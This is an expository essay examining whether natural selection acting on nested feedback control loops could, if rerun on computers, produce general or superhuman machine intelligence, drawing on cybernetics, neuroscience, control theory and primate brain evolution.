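# Could evolutionary selection on linked control loops produce general intelligence in machines?

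## What is the claim, and which ideas does it rest on?

The evolutionary argument for machine intelligence starts from the fact that natural selection, which has no foresight, produced animals that reason, plan and invent. If an unguided process could do this with cells, people should be able to do it with machines, either by running a similar process on computers or by finding a shorter route. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, made this argument from the natural history of animals, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced it to two premises.

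A more specific version of the claim describes what selection had to work with. It holds that organisms consist of feedback mechanisms, small ones inside larger ones, that keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within bounds. As the surroundings of some animals grew more complicated, selection linked these mechanisms and added to them, until at least one lineage had general intelligence. The same process in software might then produce intelligent machines, and if it kept running it might take them past human ability. No single author defends all of this. The parts come from cybernetics, robotics, philosophy and theoretical biology, and one can accept some of them and reject others.

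### Terms

A control loop is a mechanism that senses a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. The usual example is a thermostat. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a gas-fired one in which a capsule swells as the temperature rises and moves a lever that turns down the gas. The smaller flame then lets the temperature fall back. This circle of cause and effect is called feedback. If someone fits one component the wrong way round, the thermostat may drive the temperature away from the target. Linked control loops are loops that share signals, or in which one loop sets the target of another.

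Selection needs variation, heredity and differential copying. When a patient takes an antibiotic, some bacteria resist it better than others (variation), their offspring inherit the resistance (heredity), and the resistant ones leave more descendants (differential copying). After enough generations most bacteria are resistant, though nothing in the process aimed at resistance.

In artificial evolution, a computer program varies and copies candidates, but a person has to supply the rule for choosing which ones to copy, called the fitness function. A gardener who saves seed only from the tomatoes that ripen first applies such a rule by hand.

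General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many settings, including unfamiliar ones. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, give the example of a thirsty person, who can open a refrigerator at home, ask a waiter in a restaurant, or light a fire to attract a passing ship when stranded on an island. A vending machine also delivers water, but in only one way. Intelligence is measured here wholly by behaviour, following Chalmers, so the argument does not depend on whether the machines are conscious.

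A superintelligence is a system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Chess programs already beat every human player, and a superintelligence would also have that kind of lead in medicine, engineering and law. Chalmers's definition is stricter and requires a system to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The substrate of a process is the physical material it runs on. A song stays the same whether it plays from a vinyl record or a phone. The argument assumes that intelligence can also stay the same on a different substrate, so it could run on silicon chips instead of cells.

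### The four premises

With these terms the claim comes to four premises.

1. An animal's intelligence consists of linked control loops.
2. Selection, in surroundings of growing social, material and technological complexity, made those loops generally intelligent.
3. Variation and selection can do the same on computers, with resources that people can feasibly obtain.
4. Continued selection aimed at ability would carry the resulting machines past the human level.

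These premises depend on one another less than the numbering suggests. Even if "control loop" is a poor description of what brains do, selection still produced brains, and a search on computers might still find something intelligent. The premise about loops gives a reason to expect the search to be manageable, because if intelligence grows out of simple units that are each useful from the start, selection has something to favour at every step. Someone who drops that premise needs another reason to think that a search would make progress.

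### Where the premises come from

The premise about loops goes back to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s. Ashby, a psychiatrist, wanted to know how a brain that works mechanically could behave purposefully. He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps an animal's essential variables, such as blood sugar, within physiological limits. Tissues lack fuel when blood sugar falls below about 0.06 per cent, and other harm follows when it rises above about 0.18 per cent. Five mechanisms, including appetite and the kidneys, counteract any drift. He also described an anti-aircraft gun that corrects its aim using radar echoes from the target and from its own shell bursts. An observer could not tell from the gun's behaviour whether it had a human crew, so goal-seeking requires nothing unique to living things.

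An animal that can find water in an unfamiliar place does far more than a gun that follows one aircraft, and the premise depends on linked loops to make up the difference. Ashby knew that linking them was the hard part. Four variables that all act on one another contain twenty interlaced circuits. Two stable systems may become unstable when joined, and two unstable ones may form a stable whole, so no one can choose the right parts by inspecting them one at a time.

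His answer was a kind of selection. Unstable arrangements in a nervous system tend to destroy themselves and stable ones persist, much as animals that die before breeding leave no offspring. But he meant this as a theory of learning within one lifetime and attributed inborn reflexes to ordinary natural selection, so the book supports the premise about loops more directly than it supports any claim about evolution.

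Two recent works extend the idea to the whole history of life. In *The Atom of Intelligence*, Piekniewski (2023) describes organisms as control loops made of smaller control loops, from the first cell to animal societies. Pezzulo and Levin describe nested systems that correct deviations from their goals at every scale from cells to brains.

Pezzulo and Levin are also the closest source for the premise about complex surroundings. They write that evolution found a "scalable recipe for intelligence", which they explain partly by an arms race in which organisms must improve to keep up when a neighbour becomes faster or stronger. When an animal's actions reach more distant or more numerous others, it also needs new skills to predict them. Moravec adds culture, which lets animals pass on what they learn after birth and so gave complexity a new way to grow. Both works describe these pressures without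 measuring them, and neither establishes that social life, materials or tools did more than, say, diet or climate. Pezzulo and Levin also caution that life does not always move towards greater complexity.

Ashby also claimed that a mechanical search could do such work. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) answers the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select by arguing that selection can happen in two stages. A man who knows two plumbers, Green and Brown, decides to ring Green, and his secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory. The man's choice between two names (one bit of information) has led to a selection from 50,000 (15.6 bits) that he did not have to make himself. Ashby had built a device on this principle, the homeostat, in which four boxes of components acted on one another and a selector kept drawing new random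 settings until all four needles rested stably at the centre. There were about 300,000 combinations of settings, and he had not worked out in advance which ones would succeed. He noted "the closest formal similarity" between this process and Darwinian selection.

An obvious problem is how long the search would take. Ashby considered a problem with a thousand components and a hundred possible values for each. Trying every combination would take many times the age of the universe at any practical speed. If the solver can settle each component separately, there are only 100,000 values to try, which takes a little over a day at one per second. Twenty years later, Moravec similarly concluded that design effort grows exponentially with the size of each stage but only linearly with the number of stages, so building subassemblies first saves effort in both evolution and engineering.

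This is where the premise about loops matters most to the premise about computers, and the two are in some tension. Building in stages is fast to the extent that the parts are independent, but Ashby had argued earlier that the stability of linked loops belongs to the whole and cannot be inferred from the parts. Real problems lie somewhere between complete independence and complete interdependence. Ashby thought that many physical and social systems divide into nearly separate parts, but he admitted that nobody had adequately explored the question. The whole argument depends partly on how far this is true of intelligence.

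Moravec treated animals as evidence about engineering. Vertebrates and molluscs both include intelligent species, and their large brains evolved separately, so he suggested that intelligence may be easier to construct than people assume. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 reworking of the essay, he argued that if something evolved, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly difficult. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

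*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, disputes the first version. It argues that even a billion times the processing power might not be enough if the field's ideas were inadequate, and that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Both sides thought human-level machine intelligence was possible, but they disagreed about whether the obstacle was hardware or ideas.

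The flight analogy also suggests that machines could exceed human intelligence, since aircraft far surpassed birds within a few decades. Chalmers argues this more carefully, calling a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not obviously extendible. Neither is closely copying an existing brain, because a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original. Artificial evolution probably is extendible, because whoever evolved a human-level system could soon improve the algorithm and run it for longer. He accepts that this could fail if human intelligence is at a limit, or at a local peak with no easy path to higher intelligence, but he sees little reason to expect either.

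Piekniewski accepts one of the premises but disputes others. He agrees, more fully than any of the other writers, that intelligence is made of control loops, yet he rejects forecasts of superintelligence. He thinks the forecasters wrongly equate intelligence with computation, when it is the control that a physical body exerts over itself and its surroundings. He sees no fundamental reason why a digital computer could not host artificial intelligence, but he expects it to be "hugely inefficient". He therefore disputes the premise that computers could do so with feasible resources, as well as any confident prediction of what would follow. Pezzulo and Levin are more open to machine intelligence, since they think many substrates can support intelligence, but they recommend that engineers borrow design principles from biology, which is a different project from running evolution again.

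### From one sketch to two arguments

Chalmers's own brief sketch includes none of these premises about loops. He argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical and non-miraculous means, and that if evolution did that, we can produce artificial intelligence before long. He concludes that there will be artificial intelligence before long unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "artificial intelligence" a system at least as intelligent as an average human.

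Nearly all the weight falls on the "if ... then", and it can bear that weight in two quite different ways. The philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, separated them. Their argument from problem difficulty runs, in outline:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce, which means roughly that it did not take extraordinary luck.
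3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The history of life is evidence that workable designs for intelligence are common enough among possible algorithms to be found without extraordinary luck. Engineers can search for one by any method and don't have to imitate evolution.

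The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two steps and replaces the rest with the claim that people will soon have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as it took to produce human intelligence. On this view, they can then run genetic algorithms (programs that vary a population of candidates, score them with a fitness function and copy the best) and expect results comparable to those of evolution. This version matches the premise about variation and selection on computers.

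The difference matters if replaying evolution takes too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a straightforward replay would remain infeasible even after another century of growth in computing power, unless better search methods cut the computation by many orders of magnitude. That would defeat the argument from evolutionary algorithms but not the argument from problem difficulty, because engineers have options that evolution lacked. They can reason about why a design failed, change many parts at once, and take for granted things that life had to evolve, such as a supply of energy. An aeroplane designer, for example, does not need to repeat the hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution that led to wings.

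The drawback of this escape is that it depends on insight into how intelligence works. Rerunning evolution takes computing power but rather little of that insight. The argument from problem difficulty requires human engineers to have enough of it, and evolution supplies no evidence that they do. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence has to come from elsewhere, which risks circularity. A person who is optimistic enough about engineers would expect them to succeed even at problems that were extremely difficult for evolution, and so has no use for the evolutionary argument. Both versions also need the step about luck. If intelligence arose on Earth only by an extraordinary accident, its existence here is little evidence of how hard it is to build, and a faithful rerun might have to cover a vast number of planets.

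Giving up on rerunning evolution and arguing from the difficulty of the problem instead weakens the claim about control loops more than it weakens Chalmers's argument. The argument from difficulty can still support the conclusion that engineers will build intelligent machines, but it gives no reason to think they will do so through selection on linked control loops.

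## How could simple control loops build up into general intelligence?

A single control loop does very little, so if an animal's intelligence consists of linked control loops, it must come mostly from how they are linked. Some arithmetic shows what one loop achieves and what changes when a second loop sets its target.

### From one loop to two

Suppose a room would settle 10 degrees below its target without heating. A proportional controller measures the remaining error and supplies heat in proportion to it. Call the disturbance d, the remaining error x, and the controller's strength, or gain, k. The heat cancels kx degrees of the disturbance, and what is left over is the error itself:

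x = d − kx, and therefore x = d/(1 + k)

With a gain of 9, a 10-degree disturbance leaves an error of 1 degree. A gain of 99 leaves a tenth of a degree. The controller responds only to the error, so it needs no information about the cause, such as an open window or a cold night. It never removes the error completely, because with no error it would supply no heat.

The formula gives the temperature at which the room settles, but the room may not settle. Suppose the controller can cool as well as heat, and acts on a reading that is one step old. With a gain of 9 and a starting error of 10 degrees, the controller supplies 90 degrees of heat, and the room overshoots by 80. One step later it is 730 degrees too cold. Adjusting gradually prevents this. If the controller moves only a tenth of the way towards its full correction at each step, it supplies 9 degrees instead of 90, and the error falls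 to 1 degree and stays there.

A small swimming animal could have an inner loop that holds its speed near a target and an outer loop that measures hunger and sets that target. If the target is 20 centimetres per second and the gain is 9, the animal swims at 18 in still water, and an opposing current of 10 slows it only to 17. Suppose the outer loop sets the target at 4 centimetres per second for each unit of missing food. An animal that is 5 units short gets a target of 20, which drops to 4 as it eats its way to a shortage of 1 unit. Since the outer loop needs no information about currents or muscles and the inner loop needs none about food, selection could add hunger to an animal that already swam without redesigning the inner loop.

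### Cisek's evolutionary sequence

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has proposed an order in which evolution might have added such loops. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) starts with the first living chemistry and ends with a sketch of the primate brain. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* (Cisek, 2022) adds detail to the later stages. Cisek claims that nervous systems evolved by extending feedback control further and further into the world. In his account, every action has an "impetus", a condition that triggers the action and that the action tends to remove. Hunger is an impetus for feeding, and an approaching predator is one for escape. He calls the evolutionary sequence "hypothetical but plausible", and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

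The process begins with cells that keep their chemistry within limits. A cell cannot make every substance it needs, but if it moves at random whenever nutrients run low, it will probably end up somewhere with more of them, because nutrients are unevenly distributed. The control loop then passes through the outside world, and Cisek calls this kind of loop "behaviour".

In his account, early multicellular animals divided this loop into two levels more than 750 million years ago. They were shaped like an upside-down cup. Cells at the top sensed food and released hormones, while a ring of cells around the opening at the bottom contracted rhythmically. When the animal was hungry, it drew in water and filtered it if there was food nearby, and otherwise pushed water out and swam away. It fed until the local food ran out, then swam on, and kept alternating until it was no longer hungry. This resembles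 the outer loop in the swimming example, except that hunger switches between two kinds of movement instead of setting a speed.

Cisek calls this scenario hypothetical, but the chemistry of living animals supports it. In nematodes, flatworms, molluscs and vertebrates, dopamine promotes searching close to where the animal has just found food. Such distant relatives probably inherited some version of the switch from a common ancestor, but we cannot tell from the shared chemistry how that ancestor's cells were connected.

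The evidence is much better for the circuits that control approach and avoidance. The amphioxus, a small wormlike relative of the vertebrates, has a patch of light-sensitive cells at the front of its body. When a shadow falls on the patch, a circuit triggers fast swimming, which takes the animal out of the shadow. Gene-expression data suggest that this circuit corresponds to the tectum, a region of the vertebrate midbrain. In the ancestors of vertebrates, the patch split into two eyes, and each eye triggered a turn away from whatever darkened it. Later, part of the tectum acquired connections to the opposite side of the body, so the same kind of signal turned the animal towards an object and allowed it to hunt.

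Experimenters have checked this by stimulating the tectum. In the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about 520 million years ago, stimulation at some points produces escape movements, while stimulation near the front makes the animal turn towards a target and swim to it. In rodents, the middle of the corresponding structure receives visual input from above, where predators often appear, and stimulating it produces defensive behaviour. The outer parts receive input from lower down and from the whiskers, and stimulating them produces approach. In macaques, chemically activating the deep layers of this structure made the monkeys cower, try to escape and make threatening gestures.

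In *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022) review research on the lamprey from the spinal cord to the forebrain and infer a common plan for the ancestral vertebrate brain. They took part in several of the experiments Cisek cites, so their agreement confirms his reading of the anatomy but does not test it independently.

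An animal that can both approach and flee has to choose between them. In the lamprey, a small object excites approach cells, which have a low threshold, and a large looming object excites escape cells, which have a high threshold. If two predators appear together, the animal can move away from both by averaging the two escape directions. Averaging the directions of two prey animals would take it between them, so for approach, the response to one target has to suppress the responses to the others. The lamprey tectum contains the inhibitory connections needed for this.

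From here on, Cisek relies more on conjecture. He proposes that one part of the early forebrain specialised in exploiting nearby food, and that another, which later became the hippocampus, specialised in searching further afield. He also adopts other researchers' theory that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, began by cancelling the sensations that an animal's own movements cause. On this theory, it came to predict the sensory results of complex movements, which fast, heavy animals need to do.

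The move to land widened the range of control. *Neuroscience needs evolution*, the introduction to a 2022 journal issue, gives an estimate that the volume of space an animal could sense grew a millionfold. Cisek argues that distant landmarks then became useful for navigation. He also suggests that the region that became the mammalian cortex first detected affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer, such as a gap to hide in. Neurons in turtles respond to edges and motion roughly as this would require, but Cisek calls the idea speculative and knew of no experiments that had tested it.

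Anatomy and recordings from neurons show that primates have separate circuits for reaching, grasping and directing the gaze, each of which represents space in its own way. Cisek hypothesizes that these circuits prepare several possible actions at once, which then compete. A group of structures called the basal ganglia would choose between kinds of action, such as walking to a fruit or reaching for it, and the cortex would choose which fruit to grasp. Several experiments support the cortex's role in choosing within one kind of action, but the overall division of labour remains a proposal.

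The sequence stops short of abstract thought, which is outside the scope of the 2019 article. Cisek thinks it unlikely that the last few million years brought a complete redesign after nearly a billion years of gradual extension. That is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, about the step that matters most to the premise about loops. A monkey choosing between fruits is a long way from a castaway who lights a fire to attract a ship. Cisek also accepts that comparing species can show how a lineage changed without showing why, so even a perfect version of the sequence would not identify the selection pressures behind it.

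### The problem of joining loops

*The Atom of Intelligence* tells a similar history but concentrates on how loops combine. Piekniewski's basic unit, the atom of his title, is a pair of loops. An internal loop regulates a cell's chemistry, and an external loop regulates its interactions with its surroundings. The loops depend on each other because the cell's behaviour must bring in nutrients for its chemistry, which must supply the energy for that behaviour.

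When cells form a body, the pairing of internal and external loops reappears at a larger scale. Some of the cells' external loops become internal loops of the body, since a cell's surroundings now consist mostly of other cells. Nerves later added fast electrical loops to the slow hormonal ones. Piekniewski extends the pattern to language, which he treats as behaviour by which one animal tries to control what others do. He admits that the line between internal and external is partly a convenience, since a neuron deep in the brain cannot distinguish signals that began in the eye from those that began in another brain region.

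The unsolved part is how to combine small controllers into larger ones that remain stable. Ashby warned that two stable systems can become unstable when joined. Suppose two loops each halve their own error at every step. If they are then joined so that each also picks up 0.8 of the other's error, and both errors start at 1, the errors grow to 1.3, 1.69 and 2.2, and keep growing. If each picks up only 0.4, the errors fall to 0.9 and 0.81 and die away. The threshold for stability is 0.5. With eleven loops, each linked equally to the other ten, it falls to 0.05. This is an unfavourable case, because every link pushes in the same direction, while real links partly cancel. Still, someone who kept adding loops without weakening the links or arranging them carefully would soon have an unstable system.

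Piekniewski says that the field needs an equivalent of the renormalization group for control loops. In physics, that is a method for deriving how a system behaves at large scales from the rules at small scales, by averaging out detail in stages. He wants a unit with two properties: as engineers connect more of them, the whole stays stable, and it can also represent more and more complex processes. He regards his own computer-vision model as a start, but he gives no general rule for joining units. (He also thinks physical controllers have an advantage, since limited energy stops any signal from growing without bound. But a signal that stops growing at its physical maximum may still be useless for control.)

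Cisek's description of brain anatomy suggests how animals avoid part of the difficulty. Escape inhibits feeding, the chosen target suppresses its rivals, and the basal ganglia release some actions while holding back others. Loops that rarely run at the same time can rarely destabilise one another. Newer brain structures also left much of the old control in place. In his account, the early forebrain helped determine when the tectum's circuits acted, while the tectum continued to steer the body. Both arrangements keep the parts fairly separate, and Ashby expected a search to be fast under that condition.

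The drawback is that loops that take turns produce a set of separate skills. Someone who builds a shelter has to combine walking, carrying, cutting and remembering in an order that no ancestor practised. Neither Cisek nor Piekniewski explains how loops that evolved to take turns came to work together on tasks like that.

### Larger goals from smaller agents

Pezzulo and Levin describe the same growth in terms of a system's "cognitive light cone", which marks the largest goal it can pursue in space and time. A bacterium responds to the sugar concentration around it now, while a person can store sugar to bake a cake, or try to stabilise world food prices over a century that will outlast them. The cells of an axolotl, a salamander that regrows lost limbs, fall between these. Together they restore a whole limb, a far larger goal than any one cell pursues.

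The cone has other dimensions too, and they need not grow together. A honey bee covers a wide area but may plan over only a short time. Pezzulo and Levin also count the variety of means a system can use. The idea needs this addition because a device that stabilises the frequency of a continent's power grid has an enormous reach but is no more flexible than a thermostat. Pezzulo and Levin offer no unit for any of these dimensions and say that the formal tools to measure intelligence still need development. For now, the cone can describe how organisms differ but not by how much.

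They then give five design principles that they think made the expansion possible, and contrast each with common practice in artificial intelligence.

| Principle | Example | Common practice in AI, according to Pezzulo and Levin |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A bacterium changes direction more often when conditions worsen, and no one outside it supplies the goal | Designers choose the data, tasks and rewards |
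| Self-assembly from active parts | Newt kidney tubules normally take 8 to 10 cells, but when experimenters make the cells enormous, a single cell bends round to form the tube | One central system controls passive hardware |
| Continuous rebuilding | Flatworms lose their heads in a barium solution and grow new heads that work in it | Systems cope badly with changing demands |
| Use of physical constraints | Some walking robots need no active control because gravity and the shape of their bodies do the work | Few designs exploit physical laws |
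| Signalling at every level | A tail grafted onto a salamander's side slowly turns into a limb | Fixed rules govern how components communicate |

The principles are meant to explain how the light cone could grow, and signalling bears most directly on how loops join. In the salamander, the cells at the tip of the tail have no injury to repair, and no single cell contains a plan for a finger, but a target that belongs to the whole body changes what the cells do, much as hunger changed the target of the swimming loop. When this connection fails, as in cancer, the affected cells stop responding to the body's targets and go back to surviving, moving and multiplying on their own account.

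These cases establish that living tissue can pursue a target by unusual routes. They are less useful to engineers, because none of them shows when a new level will stay in control of the parts below it. Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that the five principles are neither complete nor all of the same kind.

### Does good control need a world model?

A thermostat applies one rule to one measurement, and nobody could use it to predict the effect of opening a window. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that all intelligent behaviour might work without such predictions, because an agent can keep looking at the world instead of keeping an internal copy of it. Roger Conant and Ashby had argued the opposite in 1970, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If they were right, evolving better control loops would necessarily produce world models.

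Conant and Ashby's proof does not establish this, because it covers only good regulators that are not, in their phrase, "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. A controller that tosses a coin to decide which of two identical heaters to switch on regulates perfectly well, but it falls outside the theorem because the state of the room does not determine which heater it chooses.

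The second weakness is in what the proof counts as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem is really about regulators that make their surroundings as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, such a regulator must follow a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state, and Conant and Ashby interpret that rule as the model. But the rule could assign the same action to every state, and then it would represent nothing.

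Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. They describe an agent with an internal state x in an environment with a state y. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the agent updates its state. The good set contains all the combinations of x and y that count as success, such as those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A regulating set is a collection of combinations that meets three conditions:

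- it contains at least one combination;
- all of its combinations lie within the good set;
- once the agent and environment are in it, every later step keeps them in it.

An agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

For example, a room might warm by 1 degree per step with the heater on and cool by 1 degree per step with it off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 23 degrees or more, switches it on at 21 or less, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Starting at 21 degrees with the heater on, the room warms through 22 to 23, the heater switches off, and the room cools through 22 to 21, where the heater switches on again. The regulating set therefore has four states: on at 21, on at 22, off at 23 and off at 22.

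An observer can now interpret the thermostat's state as a belief. "On" corresponds to the belief that the room is at 21 or 22 degrees, and "off" to the belief that it is at 22 or 23. These beliefs also change consistently with the thermostat's readings. Someone who knows that the room is at 21 or 22, turns on the heat and then reads 23 can conclude that it is now at 23. After the same reading, the thermostat is in the "off" state, which allows for 23. Virgo and colleagues prove that whenever an agent regulates successfully, an observer can attribute beliefs to it that stay consistent with its readings and imply that it is succeeding.

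The proof is sound, but such a model can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has a single state and keeps a door open by lying there. An observer can attribute to it the belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, and that belief never changes. At the other extreme, the theorem covers a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and determine where to look next. The theorem also depends on the observer's choices about where the agent ends and what counts as its goal. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that the only way to design a regulator is to build a model first.

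Pezzulo and Levin take a similarly broad view of models, counting anything from a bacterium's rule for changing direction to a detailed internal simulation. By that standard, nearly everything that regulates has a model, so an account of general intelligence has to explain what forces an agent to have a detailed one.

### What many goals require

Richens and colleagues answer this by considering agents that can achieve many different goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities. Each agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal may be to reach a certain state, to reach several in order, or to complete either of two such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

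They do not assume that the agent is perfect, only that it satisfies a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and the permitted shortfall δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it with a probability of at least 0.72. The bound has to hold for every goal up to depth n. The theorem then states that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out each transition probability P with an error no larger than

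√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When a transition happens half the time and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Depth matters more than reliability, since an agent that achieves only half the best success rate at depth 101 still reveals the probability to within 0.1.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often pressing a lever opens a gate. The agent has to press the lever 100 times, and it can succeed either by opening the gate at most r times or by opening it more than r times. A good agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large, and it switches near the number of openings it should expect. If it switches at around 30, the gate opens about 30 per cent of the time. The agent never reports a probability, but it could not have chosen well across all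 values of r without having that information in some form.

The result requires the agent to have many goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next moment and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is best for each goal, and the same actions can be best under many different sets of probabilities.

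They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the models the method recovered from them became more accurate at about the predicted rate. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the regret bound. The theorem's conditions are apparently stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this small.

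How much the theorem implies about animals depends on the goals it uses. A goal such as "at most 30 openings in 100 tries" is close to a bet on a probability, so an agent that bets well unsurprisingly has information about the odds. Few animals face such pure bets. Richens and colleagues expect many other sets of goals to give the same result, but they have not identified which ones. They also stress that the theorem shows only that the agent's pattern of choices contains the information. It does not show that the agent has a separate component for predictions or uses one to plan.

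Another restriction is that the agent sees everything relevant, which no animal does. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider agents that face one of several possible environments without being told which. They prove that if two environments call for different actions at the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that place with different memories in each. The agent does not have to remember differences between environments that never affect the best action.

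Their test is a corridor that ends in a fork, with a goal at the end of the upper or lower branch. In half the trials the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying one. An agent without memory reached the goal in 19 per cent of trials, and agents with memory did so in 75 to 88 per cent. The memoryless agent often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. The gap therefore overstates the benefit of memory, since an agent that just picked a branch would have succeeded half the time.

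In a more direct test, Yamin and colleagues tried to tell from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, the researchers could not tell for any of them. After the agents had tried a branch and come back, the researchers could tell with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy for those with memory, but still did no better than chance for the memoryless agent. A further theorem shows that an observer can reconstruct the local effects of actions from such a memory, on the added assumption that the memory also contains enough information to estimate the value of certain test goals.

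Together these results explain why a thermostat can regulate well without being intelligent. It has one goal, and one fixed response is good enough to achieve it. The detailed world models in these theorems come from having to achieve many multi-step goals, and controlling a single quantity well does not require such a model.

The theorems also suggest that a set of control loops could become more general by sharing predictions. An animal whose circuits each serve one purpose needs a new circuit, and perhaps many generations of selection, for each new purpose. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with an accurate model can work out what to do for any well-defined goal without further trials. Predictions that many loops can share would thus be far more useful than one additional loop. Cisek's sequence includes two plausible beginnings of such a model, the cerebellum's predictions about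 movement and the hippocampus's use of landmarks, and both improved control that the animal already had. This fits the premise about loops, but the theorems do not favour that premise, since they apply equally to an agent with no control loops among its parts.

The theorems also do not explain how an agent acquires a model. Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation choices, where a mistake could be fatal, might have been enough to produce world models in nature, without any special role for social life or uncertain food supplies. But their theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds at a wide range of goals. A lineage that faces such choices may instead die out, or it may avoid them and do well with a few simple goals, as bacteria do. Whether some animals' environments rewarded broader success is a historical question that theorems about fully formed agents cannot answer.

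## Did social life, foraging or tool use drive the growth of intelligence?

An agent that pursues many multi-step goals needs something like a world model, but a lineage will evolve one only if the benefits outweigh the energy it requires, and brain tissue uses far more energy than most other tissue. Biologists have looked for the benefits mainly in dealing with other group members, finding and extracting food, and handling objects. The premise about complex surroundings covers social, material and technological complexity without ranking them. The ranking would matter to anyone who tried to repeat the process, since an artificial world would need to contain whatever drove the growth of intelligence.

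### What each account proposes

The social account goes back to the primatologist Alison Jolly and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who argued that the complexity of primate groups favoured intelligence. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, distinguish several versions. In the Machiavellian version, which Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed, group members compete for food and mates, and an animal that can deceive its rivals gets more of both. Primates with a relatively large neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, do deceive one another more often. Dunbar and Shultz object that this cannot explain why the victims stay in the group. Some hoofed mammals gather in large herds on rich pasture, where they could exploit one another, yet they have neither Machiavellian habits nor large brains.

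The social brain hypothesis starts from the danger of predators. A large group is safer, but its members get in each other's way and want to feed, rest and travel at different times. To stay together, they must keep track of relationships, restrain themselves and form alliances. Primates in dangerous places therefore need larger groups, which require larger brains.

In the ecological account, intelligence grew because it helped animals get food. Ripe fruit is harder to find than leaves because it appears in scattered trees for short periods, so a fruit-eater benefits from remembering where and when to look. Other foods have to be dug up or taken out of shells. Dunbar and Shultz describe a study of six female baboons in which those that ate closest to the best possible diet as yearlings lived longer and had more offspring. Six animals is a very small sample, but the ecological account depends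 on this kind of evidence, because a skill evolves only if it affects reproduction.

The technical account attributes the growth of intelligence to handling objects and using tools. To crack a nut with a stone, an animal has to choose a suitable stone, coordinate its hands and anticipate what the blow will do. Making a tool adds more steps before the reward. Selection could thus favour both dexterity and an understanding of cause and effect. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, note that the cerebellum is larger in primates that extract hidden food and becomes active when monkeys use tools. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, cite research in which the complexity of a primate's object handling predicted its brain size. Complex handling went together with both tool use and extractive foraging,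 so this evidence does not cleanly separate the technical account from the ecological one.

Dunbar and Shultz object to both explanations. Most primate species show no foraging innovations and a few show many, whereas brain size varies gradually across the order. A skill that most species lack cannot explain most of that variation, but it could explain the larger brains of a few lineages, possibly including ours.

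### Problems that stay fixed and problems that grow

The accounts also differ in how much brain growth they could explain. Suppose each extra unit of brain uses 5 units of a monkey's food a day. The first extra unit helps the monkey find 10 more units of fruit a day, the second adds 8, the third 6 and the fourth 4, because by then the monkey is finding most of the fruit. Selection favours three extra units and then stops, and the limit stays there because trees do not become better at hiding fruit as monkeys become better at finding it.

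Suppose animals meet in pairs to compete for 20 units of food, and the one with the larger brain always wins. Equally matched rivals win half the time and average 10 units each. An animal with one extra unit of brain wins every time, so it gets 10 more units of food, and the extra brain uses 5 of them. Its descendants spread until every animal has the extra unit, and average winnings return to 10. Another extra unit then gives the same advantage, however large the brains already are.

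This race never reaches a point where the problem is solved, but it still has a limit, because each round leaves every animal 5 units worse off and other food has to make up the difference. An animal that gave up contests altogether and kept a small brain might eventually do best, but selection working in small steps would not easily get there.

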